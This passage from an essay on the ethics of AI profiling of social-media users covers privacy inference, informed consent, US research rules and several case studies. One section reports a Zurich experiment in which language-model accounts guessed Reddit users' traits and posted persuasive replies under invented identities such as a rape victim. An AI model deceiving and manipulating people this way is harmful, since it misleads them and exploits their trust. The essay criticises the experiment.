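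However, the inference is so weak that people may lose little privacy. A flag from the Instagram model shows only that a user is slightly more likely than average to be depressed. Software that labels the user "depressed" goes beyond that evidence, even if the user is depressed. Mainz's argument assumes correct inferences and an accurate model, so it does little to justify a classifier like this.

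Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, warn against overestimating what AI can infer. People who believe that AI can infer "everything from everything" may conclude that it is pointless to protect particular kinds of data, such as health records, a conclusion they call privacy nihilism. They blame it partly on conceptual overfitting, their term for developers forcing a complex concept to fit whatever data is convenient. Using an average smile score to measure happiness looks like a clear example. But they don't think rules about types of data are enough, because AI can infer some sensitive facts from ordinary data. They recommend also judging who receives the information and for what purpose.

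### When the inference is false

Mainz finds it strange to say that producing a false belief about someone violates their privacy, though he notes that followers of the legal scholar William Prosser might disagree. Access theories seem to support Mainz, since nobody has learned anything about the person. Rumbold and Wilson's right to privacy protects information that someone once held in private, so it would not cover a falsehood. Munch gives the example of a gay man who, according to misleading evidence, is almost certainly not gay. He sees some reason on each side of whether this inference violates the man's privacy. The conclusion is false, but it may be a true fact about the man that he is probably not gay given this evidence.

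Carnegy-Arbuthnott (2023) offers a better description of the wrong. She argues that privacy objections fail against people who dig up outdated information that is legitimately on the public record. She proposes "claims against distortion" instead, which are distinct from privacy claims but protect the same interest in how we present ourselves to others. This fits the person who recovered from depression in 2019 but is still labelled depressed because of their photos. It should also fit someone who is labelled depressed but never was.

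Suppose an employer runs the same software on two applicants' photos and it flags both as depressed, but only one is. The employer did the same thing to both for the same reason, and doesn't know which flag is right. If only true inferences can violate privacy, the employer has violated one applicant's privacy and not the other's, purely by luck. Similarly, if a burglar breaks into two safes and finds one empty, both owners can complain about the break-in, but only one has lost anything. Both applicants can likewise object to the prying. The depressed applicant can also object to being exposed, and the other to being misrepresented.

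### Does scale matter?

Mainz says it makes no difference in principle that Facebook makes inferences about many people, or that its inferences are sometimes more accurate than ours. If labelling one person wrongs nobody, then labelling a million people wrongs nobody either. That reasoning works if the acts are independent of each other, but they often aren't.

Scale can mean many pictures of one person. Rumbold and Wilson describe Creepy, a program that downloaded a user's photos and tweets and mapped any location data they contained. One location might reveal little, but the map showed clusters around the person's home, workplace and favourite places. No single post contained the home address, so someone who didn't mind each post separately could still object to the map. This doesn't refute Mainz, who would allow any number of legitimately obtained facts as starting points. But many of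 these users didn't know that their phones had recorded the locations.

Scale can also mean that one company profiles many people. *The Predictive Privacy Project*, a website by the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff, defines predictive privacy to include what others can guess about someone by matching their information with many other people's. Someone violates it by predicting sensitive information about a person without their knowledge and against their will. This definition draws attention to the role of other people's data, which is easy to miss in Mainz's examples. Jones told Tim about his truck, but the link between trucks and votes came from thousands of strangers. Jones couldn't have kept that link from Tim, and each stranger's data helped to expose people like Jones.

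Mühlhoff (2023), in *Predictive Privacy*, argues that regulators should target "prediction power", an imbalance of information between platform companies and society. Mainz doubts that it is unjust for some to have more information than others. He argues that it doesn't normally seem unfair if one person knows a lot about you and another knows nothing, because knowing something, unlike owning land, leaves just as much for others. But he is comparing two people who might know things about you, whereas Mühlhoff is concerned about the gap between the company and the people it profiles, who can't see its predictions or make similar ones about it.

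Someone who wrongly guesses that a colleague is depressed has made an honest mistake. A company that ran the Instagram depression model on a million users couldn't claim the same ignorance, because it could calculate beforehand that it would mislabel hundreds of thousands of them.

### Other wrongs besides privacy violations

Even if Mainz's principle is right, profiling may still be wrong. Mainz himself says that Facebook may act wrongly by using its inferences to manipulate voters. Rumbold and Wilson accept that infringing privacy can be justified, so sending a suicide alert may be acceptable even if it infringes someone's privacy.

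Harm and privacy violations can occur separately. A stranger might run a model on Biscuit's owner's photos, learn that the owner is non-binary, tell nobody and forget it the next day. The owner would suffer no harm, but Rumbold and Wilson would still find an infringement of privacy. The landlord who sees the dog and ends the lease harms the owner without violating their privacy.

Disrespect depends more on who is involved. Munch argues that people who commit to a relationship such as friendship also commit to its norms, and that ignoring those norms can be disrespectful. If a friend secretly used software to check your photos for signs of depression, you would probably feel more betrayed than if an advertiser did, even if the friend meant well and the advertiser learned more.

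Profiling can be unfair even when everyone consents to it. If a man agreed to be scored on his smile and was flagged only because men smile less for cameras, he would have no privacy complaint. He could still object that he was judged by a standard suited to other people.

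## Informed consent and what users expect

Apparently, none of the users in the two pet studies were asked for permission. Accepting Instagram's terms and leaving an account public is consent only in a very loose sense, though a defender of the studies could argue that it was enough.

Informed consent requires researchers to tell people what will happen to their data and what the risks are. People must understand this, agree freely and be able to withdraw later. The usual substitutes for consent meet most of these conditions poorly.

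| | Posting publicly | Accepting terms of service | Not opting out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | None, because nobody has described the profiling | Vague, because terms may mention "research" but rarely a depression label | Only if the person saw the notice |
| Understanding | People know that strangers can look, but may not know what software can infer | Poor, because few people read the terms | Unknown |
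| Voluntariness | People choose to post, but nobody offers them a choice about analysis | Weak, because refusing means having no account | Real only if the setting is easy to find |
| Withdrawal | Deleting a photo leaves copies and labels in place | Closing the account has the same limit | Usually stops only future use |

Terms of service come closest to informed consent, because they describe some uses and the person has to click "agree". But Biscuit's owner made that agreement with Instagram, not with a university in Rochester, and may have done so years before vision-language models existed.

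### Meta's three-day default

On 7 July 2026 Meta launched an image generator that let anyone tag an adult's public Instagram account and use its photos to make a new picture of that person. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026), account holders who disliked this had to opt out, and Meta did not tell them when someone made a picture of them. The feature did not infer traits, but a company could also profile people by default and not notify them.

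Many users probably learned about the setting from other users. AsiaOne's *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* (2026) describes a flurry of posts explaining how to switch it off, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members to do so. According to Android Authority, opting out would not remove pictures people had already made, even if the account holder also went private.

Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July. In an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), the company wrote that it had meant to give people control over whether others could use their public content.

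A setting gives control only to people who know it exists. Someone hiking without a phone that week would have counted as willing for three days and might never have found out. An opt-out system can't distinguish that person from someone who read the notice and was happy with it, because neither changed the setting.

Profiling by default would be even harder to refuse than image generation by default. People may see a generated picture of themselves in someone's feed, but a company can keep a label such as "depressed" in its records for years without showing it to them.

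### What American research rules require

The Common Rule, the main set of American rules on research with people, appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). It covers research that federal agencies carry out, fund or regulate, and university ethics boards apply it. Meta's age checks fall outside the rule because they are part of running a service and don't aim to produce generalizable knowledge.

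A board reviewing a photo study first has to decide whether it involves "human subjects". If the researchers never interact with anyone, that depends on whether they obtain, use or generate identifiable private information. Private information includes behaviour that people can reasonably expect nobody to observe or record, and facts that people gave for a specific purpose and expect to stay out of public view, such as medical records. A selfie on a public account doesn't fit either description.

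The word "generate" complicates this. The selfie is public, but a depression label that software derives from it looks a lot like an entry in a medical record. The definition of private information covers what people do and what they provide, and doesn't mention what software infers. But it isn't a complete list, so a cautious review board could decide that the researchers had generated private information.

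Studies that involve human subjects may still be exempt from most of the rules, including the consent requirement. Two exemptions matter for photos, and one may cover a study that the other does not. Suppose a researcher downloads 500 public Instagram accounts, runs a depression classifier on them and saves the usernames next to the labels.

The first exemption covers observation of public behaviour. Because the file identifies people, the board has to consider whether disclosing it could damage their reputations or job prospects. It could, so the study would need at least a limited review.

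The second exemption covers secondary research, which uses information that already exists. It applies if the information is publicly available, even when it identifies people, and it has no test for harm. The depression labels are not public, but the exemption appears to depend only on the material the researcher starts with, which here is the public photos. A researcher using this exemption could profile all 500 people for depression without asking them.

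Researchers can also qualify for the second exemption by recording the data without identities, never contacting the people and never trying to re-identify them. This suits researchers who only want group averages. But they couldn't qualify this way if they asked users whether their labels were right, which is the best way to test a classifier.

If no exemption applies, a board can still waive consent. In 2013 an advisory committee to HHS, the US health department, summarised the conditions in its recommendations on internet research:

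- The research poses no more than minimal risk.
- The waiver will not harm people's rights and welfare.
- The researchers could not practicably do the study without it.
- Where appropriate, the researchers inform people afterwards.

The first and third conditions leave a lot of room for judgement. The Common Rule measures minimal risk against the risks people ordinarily meet in daily life, and companies now profile people every day. A board could reason that one more profile adds little risk, and by that reasoning research without consent becomes easier to justify as commercial profiling grows. Researchers who call consent impracticable often mean that they can't get it at the scale they want. Getting signatures from 10,000 strangers is hard, but Reece and Danforth got consent from 166 people.

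### An exempted study of narcissism

Review boards tend to exempt studies of public posts or decide that they don't involve human subjects. For *Detecting Narcissistic Personality Disorder Traits on Forums* (2026), Aladağ, Özgür and colleagues collected 75,985 posts from four Reddit communities, one of them about narcissism. Two psychiatrists labelled 966 posts, and the team trained classifiers on the results. A university board in Istanbul, which applies its own rules and not the Common Rule, exempted the study from full review and waived consent because the posts were already public.

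The researchers took more care than the pet teams reported taking. They kept no usernames and paraphrased the example posts so that nobody could find the writers with a search engine. They also admit that the writers never explicitly agreed to the research and may not expect their posts to inform mental-health software.

One of the nine labels was for posts whose author "may exhibit underlying pathological grandiosity markers", even though the post contained no explicit ones. Someone who writes openly about being a narcissist has at least raised the subject, but here two psychiatrists recorded only their own suspicion. The exemption treats both writers alike because both posts were public.

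Users also had no practical way to withdraw. The posts came from an archive covering 2008 to 2019, and once the archive had copied a post, deleting it would not have removed it from the study, even if the user had known about the study.

### What the guidelines add

Guidelines for internet research recommend more than the regulations require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internet Research Ethics* explains why online research is a poor match for the common analogy of watching people in a public park, which researchers may do without asking. The line between public and private is much less clear online. A park observer also forgets most of what they see and has no searchable record of the past ten years.

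The HHS committee advised researchers to respect the norms and requests that people express in an online space, even when these are not binding. Some users wrongly believe that only a select group can see their posts. That belief may not be "reasonable" in the legal sense, but the committee thought the duty to avoid harm could still justify reviewing research that the rules exempt. Oklahoma State University's *Informed Consent for Internet Research* encourages researchers to consider how sensitive the topic is, how private the space seems to its users and how a leak could harm them.

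The committee's advice on terms of service creates a problem for anyone who treats those terms as consent. It held that posts any account holder can see are public behaviour, but also that data are clearly private if a site's terms prohibit using them for research. Instagram's terms forbid collecting information automatically without permission. On a strict reading, the same terms that supposedly show users' consent would make their photos private to an unauthorised researcher.

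None of this guidance is binding in the way the Common Rule is, and a board can exempt a study without considering it. That does not settle whether boards should exempt such studies.

### What people do when someone asks

For their depression study, Reece and Danforth asked people to share their Instagram data, and 221 of the 509 who began the survey (43%) refused. They had warned participants that someone might be able to identify them from their photos, and had promised not to publish usernames or other identifying information. They attributed the refusals to general scepticism about social-media research.

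The true refusal rate may be higher than 43%. The researchers asked for the data only after screening, so some of the 509 may have dropped out or failed the screening before they could refuse.

If Reece and Danforth had downloaded public accounts instead, their data could have included people like those 221, and nobody would have known that they objected. Peng, Chi and Luo analysed 10,536 users in their pet study. If 43% of them would also have refused, about 4,500 people were studied against their wishes. The real share was probably lower, because pets are a less sensitive subject than depression and the accounts were already public, but nobody can say how much lower without asking the users.

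Ford, Curlewis and colleagues (2019), in *Public Opinions on Using Social Media Content to Identify Users With Depression*, presented 183 British social-media users with a similar but hypothetical choice. The software they described would analyse Facebook posts for signs of depression so that charities could target advertisements for their services.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| I support the idea in general | 60.0% (96 of 160) |
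| I would consent to analysis of my own posts | 43.9% (69 of 157) |
| I would be comfortable with it without my explicit consent | 15.3% (24 of 157) |

In this sample, nearly three times as many people would have agreed to the analysis if asked as were comfortable with not being asked. Anyone who argues that users wouldn't mind should therefore say whether they mean with or without being asked. An opt-out system would include almost everybody, although few people in the sample were happy with analysis they hadn't agreed to.

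The question also began with the assumption that the technique had been "shown to work well". Existing photo classifiers for depression have not met that condition, so support for them might well be lower.

Ford and colleagues recruited respondents to their survey largely through mental-health charities, and 62% had had depressive symptoms serious enough to consider seeking help. The respondents were therefore unrepresentative of the public, but quite similar to the people such software is meant to find. The survey was also open in March 2018, when news broke that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook data, which may have made respondents warier than usual.

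Age seemed to matter, though the groups were small and the researchers didn't test whether the differences were significant. Of the 16- to 24-year-olds, 70% would have consented, compared with 32% of those aged 35 to 44.

Ford and colleagues also asked who could see different kinds of Facebook post. Only 11.5% of respondents said that they described their state of mind publicly, while 75.4% shared such posts with friends only. Software that infers mood from someone's public photos would therefore try to infer something that most of these people chose not to share with strangers. Only 23% thought that a recent low mood would be evident from their public activity, and 33 of the 44 people who answered a question about posting habits said they posted less when they felt very low.

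### Monitoring groups and labelling people

Mikal, Hurst and Conway (2016), in *Ethical issues in using Twitter for population-level depression monitoring*, found much more acceptance. They held five two-hour discussions with 26 Twitter users in the western United States, 16 of whom had a diagnosis of depression. Most were comfortable with researchers using public tweets to estimate how common depression is, if the data were anonymous and combined. One woman compared this monitoring to fluoride in drinking water, which people can't avoid but which does more good than harm.

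They became less comfortable when the discussion turned to identifying individuals. One participant with a history of depression said that if software told her she seemed to be feeling low, she might feel even lower. Others worried about stigma or about words being taken out of context.

Participants did like one kind of individual monitoring. Someone in one group suggested that a psychiatrist could track a consenting patient's mood through social media between appointments, and the three later groups mostly welcomed the idea. One man said he was bad at reporting how he had been feeling. Participants probably liked this kind of monitoring because the patient would choose it and know who received the results.

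Many participants thought that anyone who posted publicly and left the privacy settings alone had consented to analysis. This is the best evidence for implied consent, because it comes from users themselves. But some participants misunderstood what they were supposedly agreeing to. One man was not very worried about his old tweets because Twitter wouldn't let people scroll back that far. Others felt safe because they had only a few followers. Researchers can collect tweets without scrolling or following anyone, so these participants had accepted a risk they underestimated. Participants also wanted the site to explain plainly at sign-up how their data would be used. One called the terms "a wall of text that no one ever reads".

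Smaller studies of emotion and photo analysis have had similar results. In 2020 Nazanin Andalibi and Justin Buss published interviews with 13 American social-media users about software that recognises emotions, and many found it invasive and frightening. The 17 people in China who discussed AI inference from their videos in 2025 had similar fears about exposure and wrong judgements. None of these samples can show what most users think, but they are good evidence of what people object to, and the objections are fairly consistent.

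People who accept group monitoring are also relying on a distinction between groups and individuals that the software may not make, because a study of averages usually labels each person first, as the pet studies did. Mikal and colleagues' participants would probably have tolerated a chart of average smile scores, but not a saved file with one row per user. Researchers could respect that limit by deleting the individual labels after calculating the averages. Peng, Chi and Luo instead announced the release of their labelled faces.

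### People whom nobody asks

Even fully informed consent from an account holder covers only the account holder. The volunteers in the depression study handed over all their photos, many of which must have shown friends and relatives. Paid strangers then rated some of the photos, and the friends and relatives had no say in whether those strangers saw their faces.

In the narcissism study, bystanders were described in text. One label was for posts about another person who displayed narcissistic traits, and another was for posts asking whether somebody did. These posts presumably described partners, parents and bosses. Two psychiatrists were in effect reading one person's account of a conflict, and the person described had neither posted anything nor had a chance to reply.

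Researchers can't realistically ask every bystander for consent. The man in nine of the photos from Biscuit's owner might be easy to find, but the people behind him at a concert are not. It is easier to avoid processing bystanders, for example by analysing only the account holder's face and deleting the rest. That would have prevented the later pet study's attempt to work out who had a partner or child.

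Children have even less protection than the rules on consent suggest. The HHS committee warned that American law requires a parent's permission when researchers recruit children under 13 online and the children provide identifiable information. But the Common Rule's exemption for publicly available information also applies to research on children. A researcher might therefore need no permission to download a public photo of a six-year-old's birthday cake, but would need her parents' permission to ask her about her birthday online. Her parents chose to post the photo, but they did so to share her birthday with friends, and she may disagree with their choice when she is 18.

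The largest group left out of consent is everyone a model is later applied to. Reece and Danforth's volunteers agreed to help build a depression classifier. The 221 people who refused kept their photos out of the training data, but anyone with a copy of the classifier could still have run it on them.

Each volunteer's consent is partly a decision about strangers, which is the problem behind Mühlhoff's idea of predictive privacy. Even a volunteer who has nothing to hide may, by taking part, make it easier to find people who do.

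Photo profiling doesn't ask people for consent to be profiled, because the software needs only a picture that is already online. One objection is that medical research has always tested new blood tests on a few hundred volunteers before doctors use them on millions of patients, and nobody thinks those patients had to approve the original trial. But the patients usually agree to the blood test itself.

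A service could mostly solve the consent problem for account holders by asking each of them for consent again before running the classifier, and leaving out anyone who said no or didn't answer. Bystanders would still need separate protection.

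## Should people be profiled for research without their knowledge?

American rules let researchers skip consent for many studies of public posts, and researchers often do. According to Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*, only 13.9% of the Reddit studies in a 2021 review mentioned an ethics board or anything similar. But a study that follows the rules can still be unethical, and whether it should require consent may depend on its topic, such as whether it is about dogs or depression.

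### The case for not asking

A defender of profiling without people's knowledge could argue as follows:

1. The photos are public, so researchers look only at what any stranger could see.
2. Asking thousands of people is impractical.
3. Asking spoils the results, because people who agree differ from people who refuse, and people who know that someone is watching behave differently.
4. Researchers publish only group results, so they expose nobody.
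5. The knowledge helps people.

If all this is true, the study does almost no harm to each person, researchers can't do it any other way, and it is worth doing. *When is it impractical to ask informed consent?*, a systematic review, lists much the same conditions for waiving consent: minimal risk, impracticality and social value. A study has to meet all three, so a critic only has to show that it fails one of them.

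### Public photos and group results

An account can be public without its owner choosing to make it so. *Using Open, Public Data for Security Provision*, an analysis of European border checks, points out that default settings may entice people to share more widely than they want, and that someone else may have posted the information. The man in nine of the photos posted by Biscuit's owner did not choose the photos or the privacy settings.

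A defender can reply that researchers can't investigate everyone's intentions, and that looking at a public photo wrongs nobody. This is a good defence of looking, but a classifier can label someone "depressed" because of a grey photo, which a person scrolling past it doesn't do. Unless one accepts Mainz's Inference Principle, the fact that photos are public justifies collecting them much better than it justifies running a classifier on them.

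Reporting only group results can still harm the people profiled. Somebody could leak or publish the individual labels behind an average, and the average itself can do harm even if nobody ever sees the labels. *In Defence of informed consent for health record research* (Ploug, 2020) gives the example of a study that estimated the extra health-care costs of people with a body mass index between 30 and 40 at about €1,400 a year each. The study identified no one, but its result gives people a new reason to treat obese people as a burden. Peng, Chi and Luo's doubtful finding that Asian users were less happy than white users could feed a stereotype in the same way.

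However, consent wouldn't prevent this harm. A study of ten thousand willing users could find the same unflattering average, which would still reflect on group members who refused to take part. Harm to groups is therefore a reason to be careful about what to study and publish, but only a weak reason to ask each person for permission.

### Does asking ruin the research?

For *The User Behavior in Facebook and its Development from 2009 until 2014* (2015), researchers asked 11,572 users of a browser extension whether they would share their Facebook data for a study. Only 11.8% said yes, and another 21.3% said maybe. The extension was a privacy tool, so its users were probably warier than most. If 11.8% of people agreed, Peng, Chi and Luo would have had to ask about 89,000 people to get their 10,536 users.

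The researchers could have tested their main claim with far fewer people. Dog owners scored 12.6 points higher on smiles than people without pets. If users' average scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess, a study with 62 dog owners and 62 people without pets would detect a gap of that size four times out of five. Only tiny effects, such as the gap in captions, would need thousands of people.

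The need for large samples is a much stronger argument for profiling people without their knowledge when the condition is rare. If 1% of users are at high risk of suicide, a random sample needs 10,000 people to include 100 of them. Researchers can recruit through clinics instead, but then they study people who have already found help.

Asking for consent can also bias a sample. Suppose 8% of users are depressed, and 40% of them agree to take part, compared with 60% of everyone else. Only 5.5% of the sample will be depressed, so the study would underestimate the rate of depression by almost a third. *Waiving the consent requirement to mitigate bias in observational precision medicine research* makes this argument about medical studies. It also reports Rothstein and Shoben's opposing claim that researchers overestimate the bias and can correct it statistically. Such a correction works well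 only if researchers know how the people who refused differ from those who agreed, and they usually won't know this about strangers on Instagram.

Skipping consent doesn't guarantee an unbiased sample. Peng, Chi and Luo asked nobody, and their choice of hashtags still gave them two groups that probably differed in much more than pets. *When is it impractical to ask informed consent?* also distinguishes bias from impracticability, which researchers tend to confuse. Asking for consent may be practicable even if it would bias the results.

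There is some evidence that people change their behaviour when they know researchers are watching. Saha, Gupta and colleagues studied more than 300 Facebook users who agreed to share their posts (*Observer Effect in Social Media Use*). After joining, people with high cognitive ability and low neuroticism posted less than expected, and very open people posted more. Most used fewer words such as "I" and "me". But in *How we browse* (2021), only 2 of 31 participants said they had changed their web browsing during the study, though people may not notice such changes.

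The design of the Facebook study also suggests that researchers can study natural behavior without secrecy by asking volunteers for old posts. Its participants shared an average of 82 months of posts from before they enrolled, so knowing about the study couldn't have affected what they posted. Reece and Danforth likewise used photos that people had posted before anyone asked for them. Volunteers could still delete embarrassing posts before handing over an archive.

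### Does the knowledge help?

Some philosophers think people have a duty to contribute data to research. Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, argue this for health records. They appeal to the duty of easy rescue, which Peter Singer illustrated with a child drowning in a shallow pond. You must save the child if the only harm to you is muddy trousers. Similarly, if sharing a record is almost no burden to a patient and may save lives, perhaps the patient must share it. The same could apply to Biscuit's owner, who has already posted the sixty photos.

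Ploug replies that research is unlike rescuing a child from a pond. Many studies find nothing useful, and many useful findings never reach patients. People who want to prevent harm could give blood or donate to famine relief, with more certain results. He also thinks the potential harm goes beyond data leaks, because health research can add to stigma and reduce trust in doctors.

This argument is convincing against a *duty* to take part, but it doesn't refute the more modest claim that researchers may use photos without asking if the burden is trivial and the benefit real. That claim depends on the quality of the research, and the photo studies are weak. The later pet study can't show whether pets make people happier. In a population where 8% are depressed, nine in ten of the people flagged by the published depression model would not be depressed.

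Even an accurate alert would be less welcome for depression than for some other illnesses. Loch, Lopes-Rocha and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies*, describe a television reporter who was successfully treated for thyroid cancer after a viewer noticed a lump on her neck and emailed her. They argue that mental illness is different because a diagnosis carries stigma, which can stop people from seeking help, and because false alarms are common. For example, 76% of people who meet the standard criteria for psychosis risk never develop psychosis.

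### Ploug's right not to be profiled

In 2023 Ploug proposed a new legal right not to be subjected to AI profiling based on publicly available data without explicit informed consent. Orrù describes it as a negative right, meaning that it requires others to leave you alone. Other rights can sometimes outweigh it, and you can waive it by consenting. Ploug's examples concern mental health, but the right covers AI profiling for any purpose.

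His argument relies on two kinds of harm:

- **Social control.** Someone who knows or thinks they know something about you can use it to steer you. An insurer could charge more to people whom software labels depressed, and people who expected this might post only cheerful photos.
- **Stigma.** In his article on health records, Ploug uses an account in which stigma starts with a label. Others then attach a stereotype to the label and separate "us" from "them", and the labelled people lose status and face discrimination. All this requires a difference in power between those who label and those who bear the label. Profiling supplies the label cheaply, often to companies and governments that already have the power.

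People have always guessed at each other's secrets, so Ploug has to explain why they need a separate right against AI profiling. He argues that several of its features leave people more exposed to control and stigma than other kinds of data processing do. The photo studies suggest that these may include its scale and its use of signals that nobody would think to hide. People also rarely see how they have been labelled, so they can't dispute it, whereas someone who hears a colleague's gossip about them can correct it.

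These features are real, but none is unique to AI. A company could pay workers to read strangers' profiles and record who seems depressed, as two psychiatrists did with Reddit posts in the narcissism study. Orrù objects that a right aimed only at AI would not cover such cases. She also objects that people can't use the right if they never learn that somebody profiled them, and that one person's consent can expose relatives who gave none. She would prefer rules requiring whoever reuses the data to show that the new use fits the norms under which people first shared it.

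The right Ploug defends also covers harmless inferences, such as whether someone owns a dog, even though Ploug's reasons concern control and stigma, which have little to do with such cases. The best reply is that a profiler with a vision-language model can switch in seconds from asking whether someone owns a dog to asking whether she is depressed, so a rule that depended on the purpose would be hard to enforce.

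### Holm's objections

Holm argued in a published comment that people sometimes have reason to prefer social control based on accurate AI predictions. Suppose a city is going to send mental health workers to some households anyway. A resident who isn't depressed would rather the city chose those households with accurate software than by guessing from postcodes.

Holm also objected that allowing people to consent burdens them unfairly. If employers may ask applicants for permission to scan their photos, a refusal looks suspicious, and refusing would do the most harm to the applicants with the most to hide.

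In *People Should Have a Right Not to Be Subjected to AI Profiling* (2023), Ploug replied that neither objection is a reason not to introduce the right. He seems to be correct about the accuracy objection. The resident who prefers good software can consent to it, and the objection assumes accurate predictions, which nobody can yet make about depression from photos.

The burden of a right to refuse profiling is more troublesome, because employers can pressure applicants into waiving it. The right doesn't make applicants worse off in that respect, since without it employers could scan everyone and nobody could refuse, but it protects them very little. A ban on asking people to waive it would work better for jobs and insurance. Research is an easier case for Ploug, because a university that invites strangers to join a study usually has nothing to threaten them with.

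### Facebook changes the news feed

The best-known dispute about research without consent involved manipulation more than profiling. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people without telling them. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word, then hid some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts.

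The researchers argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy. But Facebook did not add the word "research" to that policy until May 2012, four months after the experiment. The journal later published an expression of concern that users had not given informed consent or had a chance to opt out.

Critics of Facebook's emotional contagion experiment mostly objected that the company had tried to change people's moods. Being observed was a small part of the problem, because software counted the words and the researchers read no posts. A defender could fairly reply that Facebook adjusts feeds all the time and that only publishing the results was unusual, but this doesn't show that users had agreed to the routine adjustments or to the experiment.

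### Zurich's secret persuaders

Researchers at the University of Zurich combined profiling with manipulation. According to their own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), they used AI accounts to reply to 1,061 posts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. For some posts, chosen at random, a language model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments. Other models then wrote a reply to suit that person.

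| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalised with guessed traits | 18.0% |
| Generic AI reply | 16.8% |
| AI trained to match the forum's style | 9.0% |
| Human replies | 2.7% |

The profiling made little difference to the replies' success. The analysis covered 478 posts, so if the three AI groups were equal in size, the personalised replies earned about two more deltas than the generic ones. The summary reports no check on whether the guessed traits were right. More than half of the original posts dropped out of the analysis because they were later deleted, but the software had already profiled some of the people who wrote them.

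Some of the AI accounts also invented identities, including a rape victim and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers said telling users would have made the study unfeasible, and apologised for breaking the forum's rules. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but judged the risks minimal. The team later decided not to publish and, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, permanently stopped using the data.

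The researchers had an ethics committee's approval, but Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, a University of Melbourne article, says the approval covered arguments based on people's values, and that the team never sought approval to use guessed personal traits instead. If so, nobody had reviewed the profiling. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the committee also advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but that its advice wasn't binding.

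The forum's moderators distinguished between observing members and manipulating them. They had taken part in earlier studies and were happy to give researchers data, especially if asked beforehand. They contrasted the Zurich experiment with OpenAI's use of a downloaded copy of the forum to test its models. This is some evidence that people tolerate the study of their public posts, though moderators can't consent for every member. Profiling lies between observation and manipulation, because it doesn't change what people see but does create new information about them.

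### Deleting an autism classifier

*Addendum* (Jaiswal, Shah and colleagues, 2024) revises the team's own paper about a study that only labelled people. The team had collected about 6.5 million tweets from people who used the hashtag #ActuallyAutistic and from a comparison group, and trained software to tell the two groups apart. Given a randomly chosen user from each group, the best model gave the hashtag user the higher score 78% of the time. The hashtag is an imperfect proxy for being autistic, since many autistic people never use it.

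The researchers hadn't obtained explicit consent, so they deleted the data and the models, which they had never shared. They warned that insurers, colleges and governments could misuse a model that predicts autism from social media, and recommended pausing this kind of research.

Most people who tweeted #ActuallyAutistic had already said publicly that they were autistic, so the classifier revealed little about them. It was a greater danger to autistic people who had never mentioned their autism. Asking the original users for consent wouldn't have protected those people. Deleting the classifier did, but the paper still explains the method, so anyone who can collect tweets could rebuild it.

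### What the alternatives cost

Researchers don't have to choose between individual consent and secrecy.

| Alternative | Cost in sample | Effect on validity |
|---|---|---|
| Data donation | High, because many people refuse | Favours willing people, but donors can confirm labels |
| Notice with opt-out | Low | Little bias if few people opt out |
| Telling people afterwards | Low, unless many withdraw | Behaviour stays natural |
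| User panel | None | May catch bad assumptions |
| Keeping no individual labels | None | Harder to recheck errors |
| Releasing no faces | None | Other teams can't repeat the analysis on the same photos |

In data donation, people choose to hand over their own archives. Orrù reports a proposal by Nicholas, Onie and Larsen to limit mental health research to data that users have explicitly donated. Of the alternatives in the table, donation loses the most participants, but it is the only one that routinely lets researchers ask people whether a label is right. For a classifier, 200 donors with known answers may be more useful than 10,000 strangers without them.

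An opt-out design keeps most people in the sample because most do nothing. On Instagram, though, the notice has to reach people, and a team that can message every user could ask for consent in the same message. Compared with asking for consent, opt-out adds the people who never open the message.

Telling people afterwards suits studies that would fail if participants knew the topic. The Hungarian pet survey used a milder form of this approach, hiding only its topic. But researchers must then keep a way to contact people, which conflicts with deleting identifying details. A message that reads "our software labelled you depressed" could also do more harm than the study did.

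A panel of perhaps thirty users with similar accounts could review a study's plan before the research starts. They can't consent for others, but they might have told Peng, Chi and Luo that sisters often share a flat. Jaiswal and colleagues similarly recommend surveying autistic people on whether such research would be useful to them.

A team that deletes all individual labels can't later apply TeBlunthuis and colleagues' remedy for classifier errors, which requires a sample that people have checked by hand. The team could check a sample before deleting the labels, or keep labels only for a small group of volunteers. Withholding faces doesn't limit the team's own research. Other researchers lose a convenient dataset, but the team could publish its code and group totals instead.

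### A pet study and a depression study

Suppose a team takes 3,000 random public accounts, counts dog photos, scores the owners' smiles, and publishes the average score for people with and without dogs. The team doesn't analyze anyone else's face, has a user panel review the plan, and deletes the labels after checking a sample. People who post photos of their dogs mean others to see them, and few would be harmed if the label "dog owner" leaked. Doing this study without individual consent seems defensible, preferably with a public notice and a way to opt out.

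That defence is weakest on the study's benefit. The study still couldn't show whether dogs make people happier, so researchers would intrude slightly on 3,000 people to learn very little. The Hungarian survey's design, which requires contacting people anyway, suits that question better.

The actual pet studies went further than this imaginary one. The later team also guessed users' race and whether they had partners or children, and announced the release of faces. Those steps need a stronger justification than an interest in pets.

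Researchers should ask for consent before inferring depression from people's photos. Depression carries stigma, people don't expect their photos to reveal it, and most of those flagged would not be depressed. The argument that asking is impractical is also weaker than in a study of pets, because researchers have to find out who is depressed to test their classifier. Reece and Danforth had to question people about their symptoms, so asking for their photos as well took little extra effort.

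One kind of depression research might still go without individual consent. Mikal and colleagues' participants mostly accepted anonymous monitoring of how common depression is in a population, and a sample of volunteers would be a poor guide to that. But the software would have to be much better. Researchers can estimate how common a trait is by correcting the share of flagged people for known errors:

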